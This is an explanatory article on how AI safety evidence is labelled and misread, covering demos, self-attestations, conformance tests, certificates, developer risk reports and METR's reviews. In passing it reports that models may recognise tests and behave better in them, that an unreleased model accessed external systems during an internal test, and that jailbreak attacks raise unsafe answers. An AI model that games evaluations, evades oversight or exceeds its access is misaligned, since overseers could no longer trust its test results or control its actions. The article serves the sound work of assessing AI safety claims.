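# Demos, self-attestations, tests and certificates: how AI safety evidence is labelled and how readers misread it

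## What do a demo, a self-attestation, a conformance test and a certificate each establish?

Companies that build AI systems, and companies that sell tools for controlling them, publish evidence that their products are safe. This evidence may be a recording of the product behaving well, a signed statement from the maker, a score on a published test, or a certificate from an outside body. All of these are safety artifacts, meaning documents, test results, demonstrations or marks offered as evidence about an AI system's safety, but they can support very different claims. Most of the vocabulary for telling them apart predates modern AI and comes from product safety, accounting and software security, where buyers have long had to decide how far to believe a seller.

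Readers hope a safety artifact will give them assurance, meaning justified confidence in a stated claim, based on evidence that someone has checked against criteria. That person can work for the company that made the system. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025), a British government paper, lists firms that develop and deploy AI systems among those who can carry out assurance, alongside independent providers. Self-assessment is the usual form in law. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) counted 136 provisions, of which 90 provide for self-assessment and 30 allow assessment by an independent third party (some allow either).

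### One filter, four artifacts

Suppose a company called Marlow sells a filter for AI agents, which are AI systems that take actions such as reading files and sending email on someone's behalf. A shop has given an agent access to its customer records to answer complaints. Marlow's filter reads every message the agent is about to send and blocks any that would show a customer's data to someone with no right to see it. Marlow has just released version 2.1 and offers four pieces of evidence for it.

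The first is a demo: one or a few chosen runs that show a system or tool can behave in a certain way. In a two-minute video, a Marlow employee poses as a courier and asks the agent for a customer's home address. The agent drafts a reply with the address in it, and the filter stops the reply. So the filter can catch a leak of this kind. How often it does so is anyone's guess, since Marlow picked the run and may have recorded twenty others. (Demos are lopsided in this way. One honest video of an address slipping through would prove that the filter can leak, and no number of good videos would undo that.)

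Marlow also issues a self-attestation, a formal statement by the maker that its own product or practice meets stated requirements. The head of engineering signs a page declaring that version 2.1 meets the six requirements of Marlow's data-protection policy, one of which is to stop at least 95% of leaks overall. The signature commits Marlow to a specific claim that customers or a regulator can later hold it to. How well supported the claim is depends on the testing behind it. In this case, Marlow ran 40,000 simulated conversations in five languages, and the filter stopped 96% of the leaks.

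A conformance test is a fixed procedure that checks a product against a published specification. Suppose an industry group has published such a test for filters like this. It uses 1,000 English emails, half of which leak customer data and half of which are harmless. To pass, a filter must stop at least 98% of the leaks and at most 2% of the harmless emails. Version 2.1 passes because it stops 493 of the 500 leaks (98.6%) and 6 of the 500 harmless emails (1.2%). Anyone with the same emails and the same version can repeat the test. But the filter still missed seven leaks, and the test doesn't cover attachments or people trying to evade the filter.

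Third-party certification is a statement of conformity issued by a body independent of both maker and buyer. The certification body reads the test report, confirms that the tested version is the one Marlow ships, and visits Marlow to see how it controls new releases. It then issues a certificate, valid for twelve months, stating that version 2.1 conforms to the industry specification at its default settings and for English email. The certificate shows that someone outside the sale has judged the evidence sufficient, but it relies on the same specification, which doesn't cover attachments.

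Five questions bring out what separates the artifacts.

| | Demo | Self-attestation | Conformance test | Certificate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who checked? | Marlow | Marlow | A laboratory that Marlow hired | A certification body independent of Marlow and the shop |
| Against which criteria? | None stated | Marlow's own six requirements | The industry specification | The industry specification |
| With how much evidence? | One chosen run | 40,000 simulated conversations | 1,000 emails | The test report and a visit |
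| For what scope? | One request in one set-up | Version 2.1, five languages, every kind of message | Version 2.1, English email | Version 2.1, default settings, English email |
| Until when? | The day of the recording | No end date | The day of the test | Twelve months, with a check after six |

Criteria deserve more suspicion than they usually get. *ABC's of Conformity Assessment* (Carnahan and Phelps, 2018), a primer from the US standards agency NIST, gives the example of a coffee pot. A standard that covers the cord but not the heating element is little help to a buyer who wants to know that the pot is electrically safe, however carefully a laboratory applies the standard. The Marlow specification has the same kind of gap with attachments.

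Scope means the product version, configuration, risks and period that a piece of evidence covers, and it is easy to lose track of with AI products. Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *FLARE-AI*, surveyed twelve systems for reporting AI flaws and found that most request only the model's name or leave further details to a free-text box. Yet Anthropic's Claude, for example, comes in several families, versions and modes, and people reach it through a website, a programming interface or other companies' software. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, argue that an evaluator's finding should apply to a defined service, with its version, permitted uses and operating environment written down, and never to a developer or brand in general. They add that a new version calls for a fresh review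 and that a finding from one setting doesn't automatically carry over to another. If Marlow ships version 2.2 next month, or the shop lets its agent post on social media, none of the four artifacts covers the new situation.

### Parties, declarations and certificates

*Conformity assessment* (ISO/IEC 17000, 2020), published by the two main international standards bodies, sets out the standard vocabulary for such checks. It defines conformity assessment as the "demonstration that specified requirements are fulfilled". This sense of "demonstration" has little to do with a demo, because someone must first have stated a requirement. Marlow's video includes no stated requirement, so the standard's vocabulary does not cover it.

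The standard divides the work into stages. First, someone determines the facts, for instance by testing. Someone then reviews the results and decides whether they show that the object meets the requirements. A statement of conformity can be issued only after that decision, and the standard calls this step attestation. Carnahan and Phelps write that a test "does not include an attestation". The laboratory's figure of 493 out of 500 is evidence for a statement of conformity that Marlow or a certifier may later make.

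Who does the work matters as much as the stage. The ISO/IEC standard distinguishes three parties:

- A first party provides the object or is itself the object. Designers, owners, investors and advertisers count as well, and so does an outside consultant who acts on the provider's behalf and under its control.
- A second party has a user's interest in the object. The obvious case is a buyer, but the standard also puts consumer groups here, and regulators who protect consumers.
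- A third party is independent of the provider and has no user interest. Independence means freedom from another's control or authority.

Researchers who audit algorithms use the same three labels differently. In *Addressing the regulatory gap* (2024), a second-party audit is one that a contractor, such as a big accounting firm, performs for the developer, and a third-party audit is one whose auditor has no contract with the developer. Marlow pays its certification body, as makers commonly do. The certifier is a third party under the ISO/IEC definitions, because Marlow doesn't control it, but a second party under the audit researchers' definitions. "Independent third-party evaluation" can therefore describe two different arrangements, and a reader has to find out which definitions the writer is using.

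Statements of conformity are named according to who makes them. The standard calls a first-party attestation a declaration, which is the formal name for a self-attestation, and a third-party attestation a certification. Second-party attestation has no name of its own. Accreditation is also a third-party attestation, but it applies to a certifier or laboratory and conveys that the body is competent, impartial and consistent in particular tasks. A filter can therefore be certified, but only the body that certifies or tests it can be accredited.

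Carnahan and Phelps note that accreditation bodies, which sit at the top of the chain of checkers, declare their own compliance with the standard that governs them. Other accreditors often back up this self-attestation with a peer assessment. According to Kalkar and colleagues, neither the criteria nor the institutions to accredit or certify AI evaluators exist yet.

Certificates also differ in what they cover. A product certificate covers the product, while a management-system certificate covers how an organisation runs its affairs, such as how it handles information security. A company can hold a management-system certificate and still sell a poor filter. Management-system certificates already exist for AI companies.

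The standard defines surveillance as repeating the checks so that a statement stays valid. The body that issued the statement can suspend it for a time or withdraw it. Carnahan and Phelps describe how the US communications regulator requires certifiers of radio transmitters to take samples from suppliers or the market, retest them and report every year. A demo or a bare test score has no such process for rechecking or withdrawing it as it ages.

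### Three meanings of "attestation"

In the ISO/IEC sense, an attestation is any statement of conformity that follows from a decision, and the maker may issue it. Two other professions use the word differently.

In American accounting, attestation means an independent accountant reporting on somebody else's claim. PCAOB's *Attest Engagements*, a standard from the body that oversees the auditors of US public companies, covers work in which an accountant reports on a subject, or on an assertion about it, for which another party is responsible. The accountant must not take on that party's role. The company's own claim is called an "assertion", so "self-attestation" is close to a contradiction in terms. The accountant may carry out an examination, carry out a less demanding review, or list the findings from procedures agreed beforehand. Journal of Accountancy's *Proposed revisions to examination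 and review engagements in the attestation standards* associates an examination with "reasonable" assurance and a review with "limited" assurance.

Accountants require criteria to be objective, measurable, complete and relevant, but they let the client choose them. The PCAOB gives customer satisfaction as an example. One company might measure it by whether it resolved every complaint to the customer's satisfaction, another by repeat purchases in the following three months. An accountant could give both companies a clean report, though the reports would cover different things.

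Software engineers use "attestation" in a narrower, more mechanical sense. SLSA's *Software attestations*, part of a framework for securing the supply of software, defines an attestation as an authenticated, machine-readable statement about a piece of software. The statement identifies the exact file, usually by a cryptographic fingerprint, and makes a claim about it, such as which source code and build commands produced it. The signature establishes only who made the statement. If Marlow's build system signs such a record, the shop can confirm that the file it downloaded is the one Marlow built, but the filter inside could still be useless. GitHub's *Artifact attestations*, the documentation for a widely used service of this type, warns that the records are "not a guarantee that an artifact is secure" and that they bring no security benefit unless somebody verifies them.

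*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to AI safety tests. An AI developer and an auditor who don't trust each other use a sealed area of a processor. The developer loads the encrypted model into it, and the auditor loads the encrypted test. The processor runs the test and signs a record that binds the result to fingerprints of the model, test code and test data. The record goes into a public log, and a user who later talks to the model can get proof that the answers come from the same model that was tested.

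They tried it on a compressed version of Meta's Llama 3.1 model, with 500 prompts for each of three tests. On the test for toxic language, the model produced toxic text instead of refusing in 2.4% of cases. The signed record confirms that the test produced this figure, just as it would confirm a figure of zero. If one trusts the maker of the processor, the record rules out a swapped model or an edited score, which makes it better evidence than a developer's word. It can't show that the test was a good one or that anyone judged 2.4% acceptable.

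In "the vendor provides an attestation," the word "attestation" may mean the vendor's own promise, an accountant's report on that promise, or a signed log entry.

### Why the forms are not a ladder

Other things equal, a check by someone with nothing to gain deserves more belief. That gives some reason to rank a demo lowest, followed by a self-attestation, a conformance test and a certificate, but other things are seldom equal.

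A conformance test produces evidence, while a self-attestation and a certificate are conclusions that somebody draws from evidence. Carnahan and Phelps point out that a supplier's declaration may rest on reports from independent laboratories, and that manufacturers' in-house laboratories can also do testing. A declaration backed by a strong outside test may deserve more trust than a certificate based on a weak one.

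The independence and breadth of an assessment also vary more or less separately. *Assessing AI* (Bogen, 2025), a report for the Center for Democracy & Technology, places assessments on two axes, scope and independence. Scope runs from open-ended exploration of possible harms to a single defined metric. Independence depends on whether the developer controls what assessors may examine, ask and publish. An outsider can therefore explore broadly, and an insider can run one precise and useful test.

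An outside check can rest on less evidence than an internal one. *Auditing Recommender Systems* (2023) notes that a company's own auditors have privileged access to internal documents and data, while outsiders may have to rely on what is public. Kalkar and colleagues cite reports that AI developers restrict evaluators' access to model details and set very short deadlines. They use Smith, McKenzie and Jones's phrase "reviewing assertions with a stamp on them" to describe an outside check limited to what the developer chooses to show.

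Suppose the internal report on Marlow's filter breaks down its failures in the 40,000 conversations. The filter missed 9% of card numbers that the agent had written out in words, and 31% of leaks in attachments. Attachments were rare in the simulation, so the overall figure still came to 96% and the self-attestation was true. The 31% figure would be decisive for a shop whose agent sends invoices as attachments, but the certificate gives no information about attachments.

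However, Marlow decides whether the shop ever sees that report. A company that found a miss rate of 31% has a strong incentive to publish only the 96%. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026) says that AI companies' evaluations of their own models are often methodologically sophisticated and commendably open, but argues that they can't be credible on their own because the company is evaluating itself. That seems right for a bare summary, but it is less convincing when the company shares its method and raw results and somebody else can rerun part of the work.

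Having an outside body issue the certificate doesn't remove the conflict of interest if the maker can shop around for a certifier. Kalkar and colleagues give the example of credit-rating agencies before 2008. Banks paid for the ratings of their own securities, and a bank that didn't get the top grade from one agency could go to another. Although the agencies were separate companies, their grades failed to reflect the risk.

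How much independence a buyer should insist on depends on how much harm a failure would do. Carnahan and Phelps consider a supplier's declaration suitable where nonconformity would do little harm, or where there are penalties and ways to pull bad products from the market. Kalkar and colleagues accept that a developer's internal testing is sometimes enough, depending on how the model is used. The same model might need an independent evaluation when it screens job applicants but not when it drafts emails. For Marlow's filter, a shop that holds only names and order numbers might reasonably settle for the self-attestation and the report behind it, while a hospital would want an outsider to test the filter on attachments.

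## How do AI developers and safety tools describe their own evidence?

The companies that build the most capable AI models publish many documents about their own products, with titles that are easy to confuse. A system card is a developer's report on an AI model's tests and safeguards at release. A risk report is published at intervals and covers all of a company's models, including unreleased ones. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use.

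Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, publishes a risk report every three to six months. It described its February 2026 report as an evaluation of how far its systems "pose catastrophic risk", given what the models can do and the safeguards around them. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, has turned to safety cases, which *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes as evidence-based safety arguments. OpenAI said in the same paper that it requires a review before a model moves from research to use by staff and from there to release. An argument has an advantage over a list of results because a critic can point to the step that fails.

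A system card is mostly a test report written by the model's developer. It becomes a self-attestation where the developer states that the model meets a requirement, usually one from the developer's own safety policy. Under OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework, the company won't deploy a model above its "High" capability threshold until the risks are "sufficiently minimized". A group of OpenAI leaders recommends which safeguards are enough, senior management accepts or rejects the advice, and a board committee oversees the decision. OpenAI therefore sets the requirement and decides when a model has met it, much as Marlow's head of engineering signed off the filter against Marlow's own policy.

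### From "tested" to "ruled out"

"We tested the model for X" describes an activity, "we found no X" describes a result, and "we ruled out X" is a conclusion about everything the model might do. Each claim needs much more evidence than the one before it, but they can look interchangeable in a summary.

A test of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026 ruled out very little about the model's abilities. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a Berkeley nonprofit that evaluates the most capable models, ran Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks (METR, 2026). It hoped to find a quick upper bound, meaning a level of ability that the model clearly doesn't reach. But Mythos 5 solved some tasks that every public model METR had tried before had failed. METR reported that it was "not able to upper-bound" the model's capabilities and would need more hard tasks to do so by testing alone.

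METR still reached a judgement, drawing on past trends and some information from Anthropic. It thought that Mythos 5 probably couldn't "fully and reliably automate R&D" on cutting-edge projects that last several weeks. That judgement would hold even if the model could automate such a project unreliably, automate most of one, or finish a three-day project by itself, so "METR found that Mythos 5 can't automate research" is not a fair summary.

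Anthropic's own risk reports rely on graded words. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, devotes its longest argument to misalignment, which means an AI system pursuing aims that its developers didn't intend. The argument consists of eight numbered claims. In the third, Anthropic rates it "very unlikely" that its models have misalignment that is severe, present across most situations and still unknown to the company. Four supporting claims sit underneath, and each has a weaker grade:

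- Experience with earlier Anthropic models makes such misalignment "unlikely".
- Experience with training processes that researchers designed to be adversarial makes it "somewhat unlikely".
- It is "somewhat unlikely" that the training these models actually went through produced it.
- The company's alignment assessment makes it "unlikely".

Weaker grades can be combined into a stronger one if the lines of evidence can fail separately. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that each of four checks would miss a severe hidden fault one time in three. If the checks are independent, all four miss it one time in 81. If two of them always fail together, they count as one check, and the chance triples to one in 27. Anthropic lists as a limitation that "evaluation awareness may be more prevalent than we believe", meaning that models may recognise tests and behave better in them. That could make the alignment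 assessment unreliable, and if earlier models did the same, some of the experience with them would be unreliable too. So whether "very unlikely" is justified depends partly on how much the four checks have in common, which readers can't tell from the four grades.

Anthropic does state its limits plainly. It concedes that models might have stronger hidden capabilities than it believes, and that relevant capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale. But the list of limitations starts on page 67, fifty pages after the section opens, while the executive summary starts on page 9. Few people who see the rating will get as far as page 67. (Five pages later comes a review of the assessment by Claude, so one of the reviewers belongs to the family of products under review.)

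### Sample output in tool documentation

Makers of safety tools have a smaller version of the same problem. Their main document is usually a README, the text file people see first when they open a software project. Suppose Marlow's README includes a sample report with the line "50 of 50 leaks blocked", which an engineer typed in to show the layout. The paragraph above the report explains that the figures are illustrative. A buyer's colleague then pastes a picture of the report, without that paragraph, into a purchasing memo, where the invented number looks like a test result. If Marlow had printed "sample data" inside the report, the picture would have included the warning.

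Users of an evaluation tool can also attach its maker's name to claims that the maker never checked. If Marlow publishes its test kit for free, a shop can run the kit on its own agent and advertise the agent as "Marlow-tested". That label is a self-attestation, because the shop ran the test itself, perhaps after changing the settings. Marlow did not judge the agent and may not know that the shop exists.

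A useful disclaimer names the wrong conclusion that a reader is likely to draw. GitHub, for example, warns that its signed build records don't guarantee a secure product. A general refusal of all warranties protects the maker legally but helps the reader much less, because it applies equally to carefully and carelessly made tools.

### How outside testers appear in a developer's report

Developers often mention outside testers in their own documents, which can make the testing seem more independent than it was. METR reviewed Anthropic's material three times between September and November 2026, on different terms each time. The first review was a summary that METR (2026) wrote for the Claude Mythos 5.1 system card. The second was *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). METR had much deeper access for the third,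 *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (METR, 2026).

| Review | What METR worked from | Anthropic's control over the text |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5.1 system card, September (METR) | Mainly information from Anthropic: scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview. METR added a few tests of its own over ten working days | Anthropic could review and edit METR's draft, and METR signed off on the final version |
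| Misalignment section, October (Jurkovic and colleagues) | Anthropic's internal version of the risk report and nothing else | Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part, and redacted nothing |
| Automated research section, November (METR) | A private version of the risk report and extensive other internal data | Anthropic could redact non-public information, and METR could disclose that it had done so and whether the findings depended on it |

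Most of the evidence in METR's September work came from Anthropic. "METR evaluated the model" would be a true description of that work, but a reader would probably picture METR running the tests. METR listed its sources on its own page, below a "Note on independence" where it disclosed that it worked unpaid and that Anthropic could edit the text.

Relying on the developer's word can strengthen an outside test. When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025, it asked the company to fill in an "assurance checklist". METR's *Progress Report* (2025) says the answers, which only OpenAI could have supplied, raised METR's confidence that the measured capabilities were not misleading. The checklist was a self-attestation within an external test, and METR labelled it as such.

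Redactions need labels too. In its sabotage risk report on Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic said it had cut text either because the text could help people misuse AI or because it was commercially sensitive "to a degree not justified by any commensurate public benefit". Anthropic itself weighs commercial sensitivity against public benefit, so readers have to take its word that such a cut was harmless unless an outsider has seen the full text. METR saw an unredacted version, and its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) found the evidence "generally clearly represented", though METR wanted more analysis in places.

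METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR states at the start that, except where it notes otherwise, the companies withheld nothing important to its conclusions. This statement could serve as a model, because explaining how redactions affect the conclusions is more useful to readers than counting them.

### The August risk report and METR's review

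The dispute over how fast AI is accelerating Anthropic's research began with a February 2026 report, in which Anthropic argued that there was very low risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, or any weaker Anthropic model, automating research and development. METR (2026) reviewed the argument in May and called Anthropic's evidence "inadequate to establish this". It agreed with the conclusion only because of other evidence that had come in since the model's release, including its own tests. Anthropic had relied on a survey of staff who used the model. METR objected to the survey's small sample, its coarse questions and their framing, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a negative one.

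A developer can be right about safety and still publish a poor case for it. A reader who checked only whether the February report's conclusion held up would have found no fault with the report.

In the public version of its August report, Anthropic acknowledged that AI was speeding up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version that METR read. In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just under two, which the company thought was more likely too high than too low. But it also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

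The factor of two matters because it is part of a threshold in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which commits the company to safeguards as its models improve. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains that Anthropic meets the threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress" if it sees, or expects to see, its models' overall capabilities improve twice as fast as in the fastest sustained period before AI contributed much to the research. AI must also be a plausible cause of the speed-up, as opposed to, say, more computing power. "Not yet by a factor of 2" therefore meant that Anthropic had not reached its own threshold.

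METR published its review on 5 November. It agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July, the report's cut-off date, was low. But it thought it plausible that the models "had crossed their early warning threshold at the time". Using figures in the private report, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. According to Brinsa, METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

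METR has the stronger argument. Anthropic's sentence was true of its central estimate, and Anthropic's belief that this estimate was probably too high counts in its favour. But the public sentence is as consistent with a speed-up of 1.2 as with one of 1.97, which would call for very different reactions. When an estimate is very close to a threshold, the most important thing to report is the uncertainty about which side the true value falls on, and Anthropic put its clearest statement of that uncertainty in the private version.

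On the same day, METR published a companion study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic had given METR internal training metrics, benchmark scores for unreleased models and interviews with researchers between 12 August and 29 October. Most of the METR staff involved concluded that, by October 2026, Anthropic's models were probably improving at clearly defined tasks about twice as fast as they had from March 2024 to October 2025. They would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or three times the earlier pace. Brinsa reports that the benchmark trend alone gave a figure of about 1.9, and that other reasonable assumptions about the difficulty of the tasks gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. A slow stretch before late 2025 may also make the later increase look bigger than it was. The study describes October and includes newer models,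 so it can't prove that the August figure was wrong for July.

Outsiders can't check much of this. METR was free to share its broadest conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder who oversees the scaling policy, responded on X that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up the research. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but defended them on commercial grounds and because the details could show other companies how to go faster. METR recorded Anthropic's rationale without endorsing it, and wrote that readers had to rely on METR's judgement "much more than would be ideal".

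Anthropic's other documents from those months described the speed-up differently. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, recalls that the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, from about six weeks before METR's study, gave an estimate of at least 1.5. The August report had instead given an upper bound. Both could be true of the same speed-up, but someone who read only the report would get a different impression from someone who read only the system card.

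In early November Anthropic told prospective investors in its share-sale filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the study and was writing in a personal capacity, thought Anthropic had already crossed it. On 10 November Anthropic amended the filing to say it had met the threshold. It said it based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. The policy counts both expected and observed progress, so Anthropic could announce this without conceding anything about July.

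### What developers are well placed to report

That episode made self-reporting look weak, but the August report also disclosed things that no outsider was likely to find. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that for eleven months Anthropic handled exchanges with its contractors without the filters meant to stop people getting help with biological weapons. A laboratory testing the public version of Claude would have found the filters working. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) highlights two more disclosures. Anthropic had an internal model that appeared to be stronger than anything it sold, and the company had raised its rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low" after recent cybersecurity incidents.

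Admissions like these are more credible than reassurances, since a company has little to gain by inventing them. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz (2026) says he had been sceptical of the whole exercise but changed his mind because Anthropic revealed so much that it "did not have to disclose", provided it was not "silently omitting the worst of it". Readers can't tell from a self-report whether the company has left out the worst.

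Developers also publish evidence quickly. On 14 August, Anthropic described its models as they stood on 15 July. METR's review of the automated research section came out almost twelve weeks later, when Anthropic already had newer models. For someone deciding whether to use a model on release day, the system card may be the only detailed evidence available.

However, a developer can only report what it has noticed. In a letter to Anthropic, Rep. Casar's office in the US Congress cited the company's own account of a safety incident in April 2026 that went undetected for about three months. Although Anthropic had the best access to the evidence all along, it began looking through its test records only on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. An honest risk report published in June could therefore have left the incident out.

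### Statements with legal weight

Some developers now face penalties for false or misleading self-attestations. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026. According to TensorFeed, it covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations and puts its heaviest duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million, which must publish a framework showing how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk. The act also forbids materially false or misleading statements about that risk, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

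New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but companies can use it to show they comply with the EU's AI Act. Companies that sign its safety chapter write a safety framework and send the EU's AI Office a report on each model the chapter covers.

These rules make it riskier to publish a false statement, which is a good reason to believe a published framework more than a blog post. They are less effective against a true statement that leaves out the doubt around it. For example, it would be hard to call "Not yet by a factor of 2" false.

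Companies also choose how much to commit to. On 28 May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework explaining how its practices "align with emerging legal requirements", including SB 53 and the EU code. Saying that practices "align with" a requirement is a looser claim than saying they meet it. In the framework itself, OpenAI describes its approach as "informed by" standards such as ISO 42001, which covers how organisations manage AI. A company can make that claim without following all of a standard, and the claim doesn't have to be certified.

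The scope is also narrower than the title suggests. The framework's risk processes apply to models that OpenAI has deployed externally, and to internal use only "in some cases", for risks that arise when a model gets around oversight mechanisms. This may not matter to a customer, but most of the danger from the risks that Anthropic and METR were arguing about comes from internal use.

Frameworks also go out of date. In May OpenAI called its older Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that by 18 August the company considered its safety rules outdated and was rewriting them, after an unreleased model had accessed external systems during an internal test. A statement that a model "complies with our safety framework" therefore needs a date and a version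 number, as does a claim about Marlow's filter.

SB 53 doesn't require an outside party to check whether a developer follows its published framework. OpenAI has publicly supported two other California bills relevant to this gap: SB 813, on infrastructure for independent safety assessments, and AB 1405, on standards for AI auditors.

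## What do outside tests and certificates for AI cover?

Lawmakers are still deciding who may assess AI developers, but buyers can already ask for several kinds of outside evidence. AILuminate grades a chat model's answers. ISO/IEC 42001 certifies how an organisation manages its AI work, and AIUC-1 certifies AI agents. The EU's AI Act will require AI systems that it classes as high-risk to carry a CE mark, the same mark found on toys and kettles. In many cases the maker can apply the mark without any outside check.

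| | AILuminate | ISO/IEC 42001 | AIUC-1 | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object | A model's answers to written prompts | An organisation's management of AI | An AI agent and the controls around it | A high-risk AI system and its maker's quality management |
| Examiner | MLCommons | A certification body | AIUC, with an audit firm | The maker or an outside body, depending on the system |
| Criteria | Mostly the results of a reference system | The standard, with controls the organisation selects | AIUC's own standard | The Act's requirements |
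| Duration | One version of the model and of the benchmark | Three years, with yearly audits | Retesting at least every quarter | Until a substantial change; outside certificates last four or five years at most |
| Claim the holder can make | "Graded Good on version 1.0" | "Our AI management system is certified" | "This agent is certified" | "This system conforms to the Act" |

### How AILuminate grades a model

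MLCommons, an industry consortium, released version 1.0 of AILuminate in December 2024. The benchmark covers twelve kinds of hazard, among them violent crime, self-harm, hate and breaches of privacy. Its roughly 24,000 prompts form two equal sets. Developers can practise on one, and MLCommons keeps the other hidden for official tests, which makes it harder to train a model to pass them. A developer that scores well on the practice prompts can't present the result as an official grade.

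The model answers each prompt once, with no follow-up. Several AI models that MLCommons tuned for the job then judge whether the answer breaks its written guidelines, and the percentage of answers that do is the violation rate. MLCommons compares this with the rate of a reference system, which it put together from small, freely available models that were among the safest of their size. The comparison decides the grade:

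| Grade | Violation rate |
|---|---|
| Poor | More than 3 times the reference rate |
| Fair | 1.5 to 3 times the reference rate |
| Good | 0.5 to 1.5 times the reference rate |
| Very Good | Less than half the reference rate |
| Excellent | Below 0.1%, whatever the reference rate |

A grade means little without the benchmark version, because a new reference system can change a model's grade even if the model stays the same. Suppose the reference system breaks the guidelines in 2% of its answers (an invented figure), or 240 violations over 12,000 hidden prompts. A model with 110 violations would be graded Very Good because it has fewer than half as many. Excellent would require fewer than 12. If MLCommons then moved to a safer reference system with a rate of 0.4%, or 48 violations, the same model would have 2.3 times the reference rate and drop to Fair.

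Excellent is the only grade defined by an absolute standard, and no model earned it in the first round of results. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 models earned Very Good, and OpenAI's GPT-4o earned Good. These models are long out of date.

The overall grade summarises all twelve hazards, so it can be better than the grade for a particular hazard. MLCommons also publishes a grade for each hazard. For a charity that runs a helpline, the grade for self-harm matters far more than the grade for copyright.

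Google, Meta and Microsoft belong to MLCommons, which has graded models from all three. No single member controls the consortium, so it can reasonably claim to be a third party in the ISO/IEC sense, but some of the companies whose models it grades also help to write the tests.

MLCommons said the tests in an earlier version, 0.5, had only negative predictive power, meaning that, as with a demo, only a bad result is conclusive. Version 1.0 still leaves out long conversations and deliberate attempts to trick a model out of its safeguards. MLCommons published a separate trial benchmark for such tricks in October 2025, and most of the models it tested gave more unsafe answers under attack. If the shop in the Marlow example runs its agent on a model graded Very Good, the grade is no evidence about whether the agent will email a customer's address to a stranger, because AILuminate tested the model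 without access to an email account or customer records.

### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers

ISO and IEC published ISO/IEC 42001 in December 2023. It sets requirements for an "AI management system", meaning the policies, roles and routines by which an organisation decides how to build, buy and use AI. An auditor checks whether the organisation has an AI policy and someone responsible for it, whether it assesses how its AI might affect people, and whether it corrects its mistakes. An annex lists 38 controls. The organisation decides which ones apply and must justify leaving any out.

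If Marlow applies for a certificate, the auditor might ask to see the test results for version 2.1 of the filter, the name of the person who approved its release and the record of what Marlow did about the failures. But the auditor doesn't have to run the filter. Marlow could get its certificate despite the filter's poor record on attachments if it had recorded the risk and the right manager had accepted that risk by the right procedure.

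The standard is still useful, because a company that keeps good records and acts on them will probably make fewer bad releases over the years, and no test of a single version can provide evidence of that. But a buyer who wants to know how well version 2.1 works needs a different document, such as a test report on that version.

Independent certification bodies, not ISO, do the audits and issue the certificates. The better ones are accredited for this work, in the United States usually by the accreditation board ANAB. Sensiba, an American accounting firm, says ANAB granted its first accreditation for ISO/IEC 42001 in September 2024, and Sensiba received its own in May 2025. Schellman (2026), a Florida audit firm, says it was the first body to receive this accreditation. The accreditation covers a firm's competence to audit management systems, not to test whether a model is dangerous.

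A certificate normally lasts three years, with a smaller audit every year and a full one before renewal. Its written scope may cover the whole company or only one division.

ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for bodies that certify management systems, sets clear rules for publicity. A certificate holder can't put the certification mark on a product or its packaging, or use the mark in any way that suggests the product conforms. It can state that its management system is certified if the statement names the organisation, the standard and the certifier. Marlow could therefore write "Marlow's AI management system is certified to ISO/IEC 42001 by [certifier]", but not "Marlow's ISO-certified filter". Anthropic followed these rules in January 2025, when it announced a certificate for its AI management system and named Schellman as the certifier.

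### SOC 2 reports and the AICPA's warnings

Companies that buy software in the United States often ask the seller for a SOC 2 report, and AI companies now supply them too. The AICPA, the professional body for American accountants, owns the scheme. A licensed accountant examines the seller's controls over its information systems. The examination can cover security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy (Umesh, 2026, *AICPA seeks feedback on proposed SOC 2 criteria update*). Security is compulsory, and the seller chooses which of the others to include.

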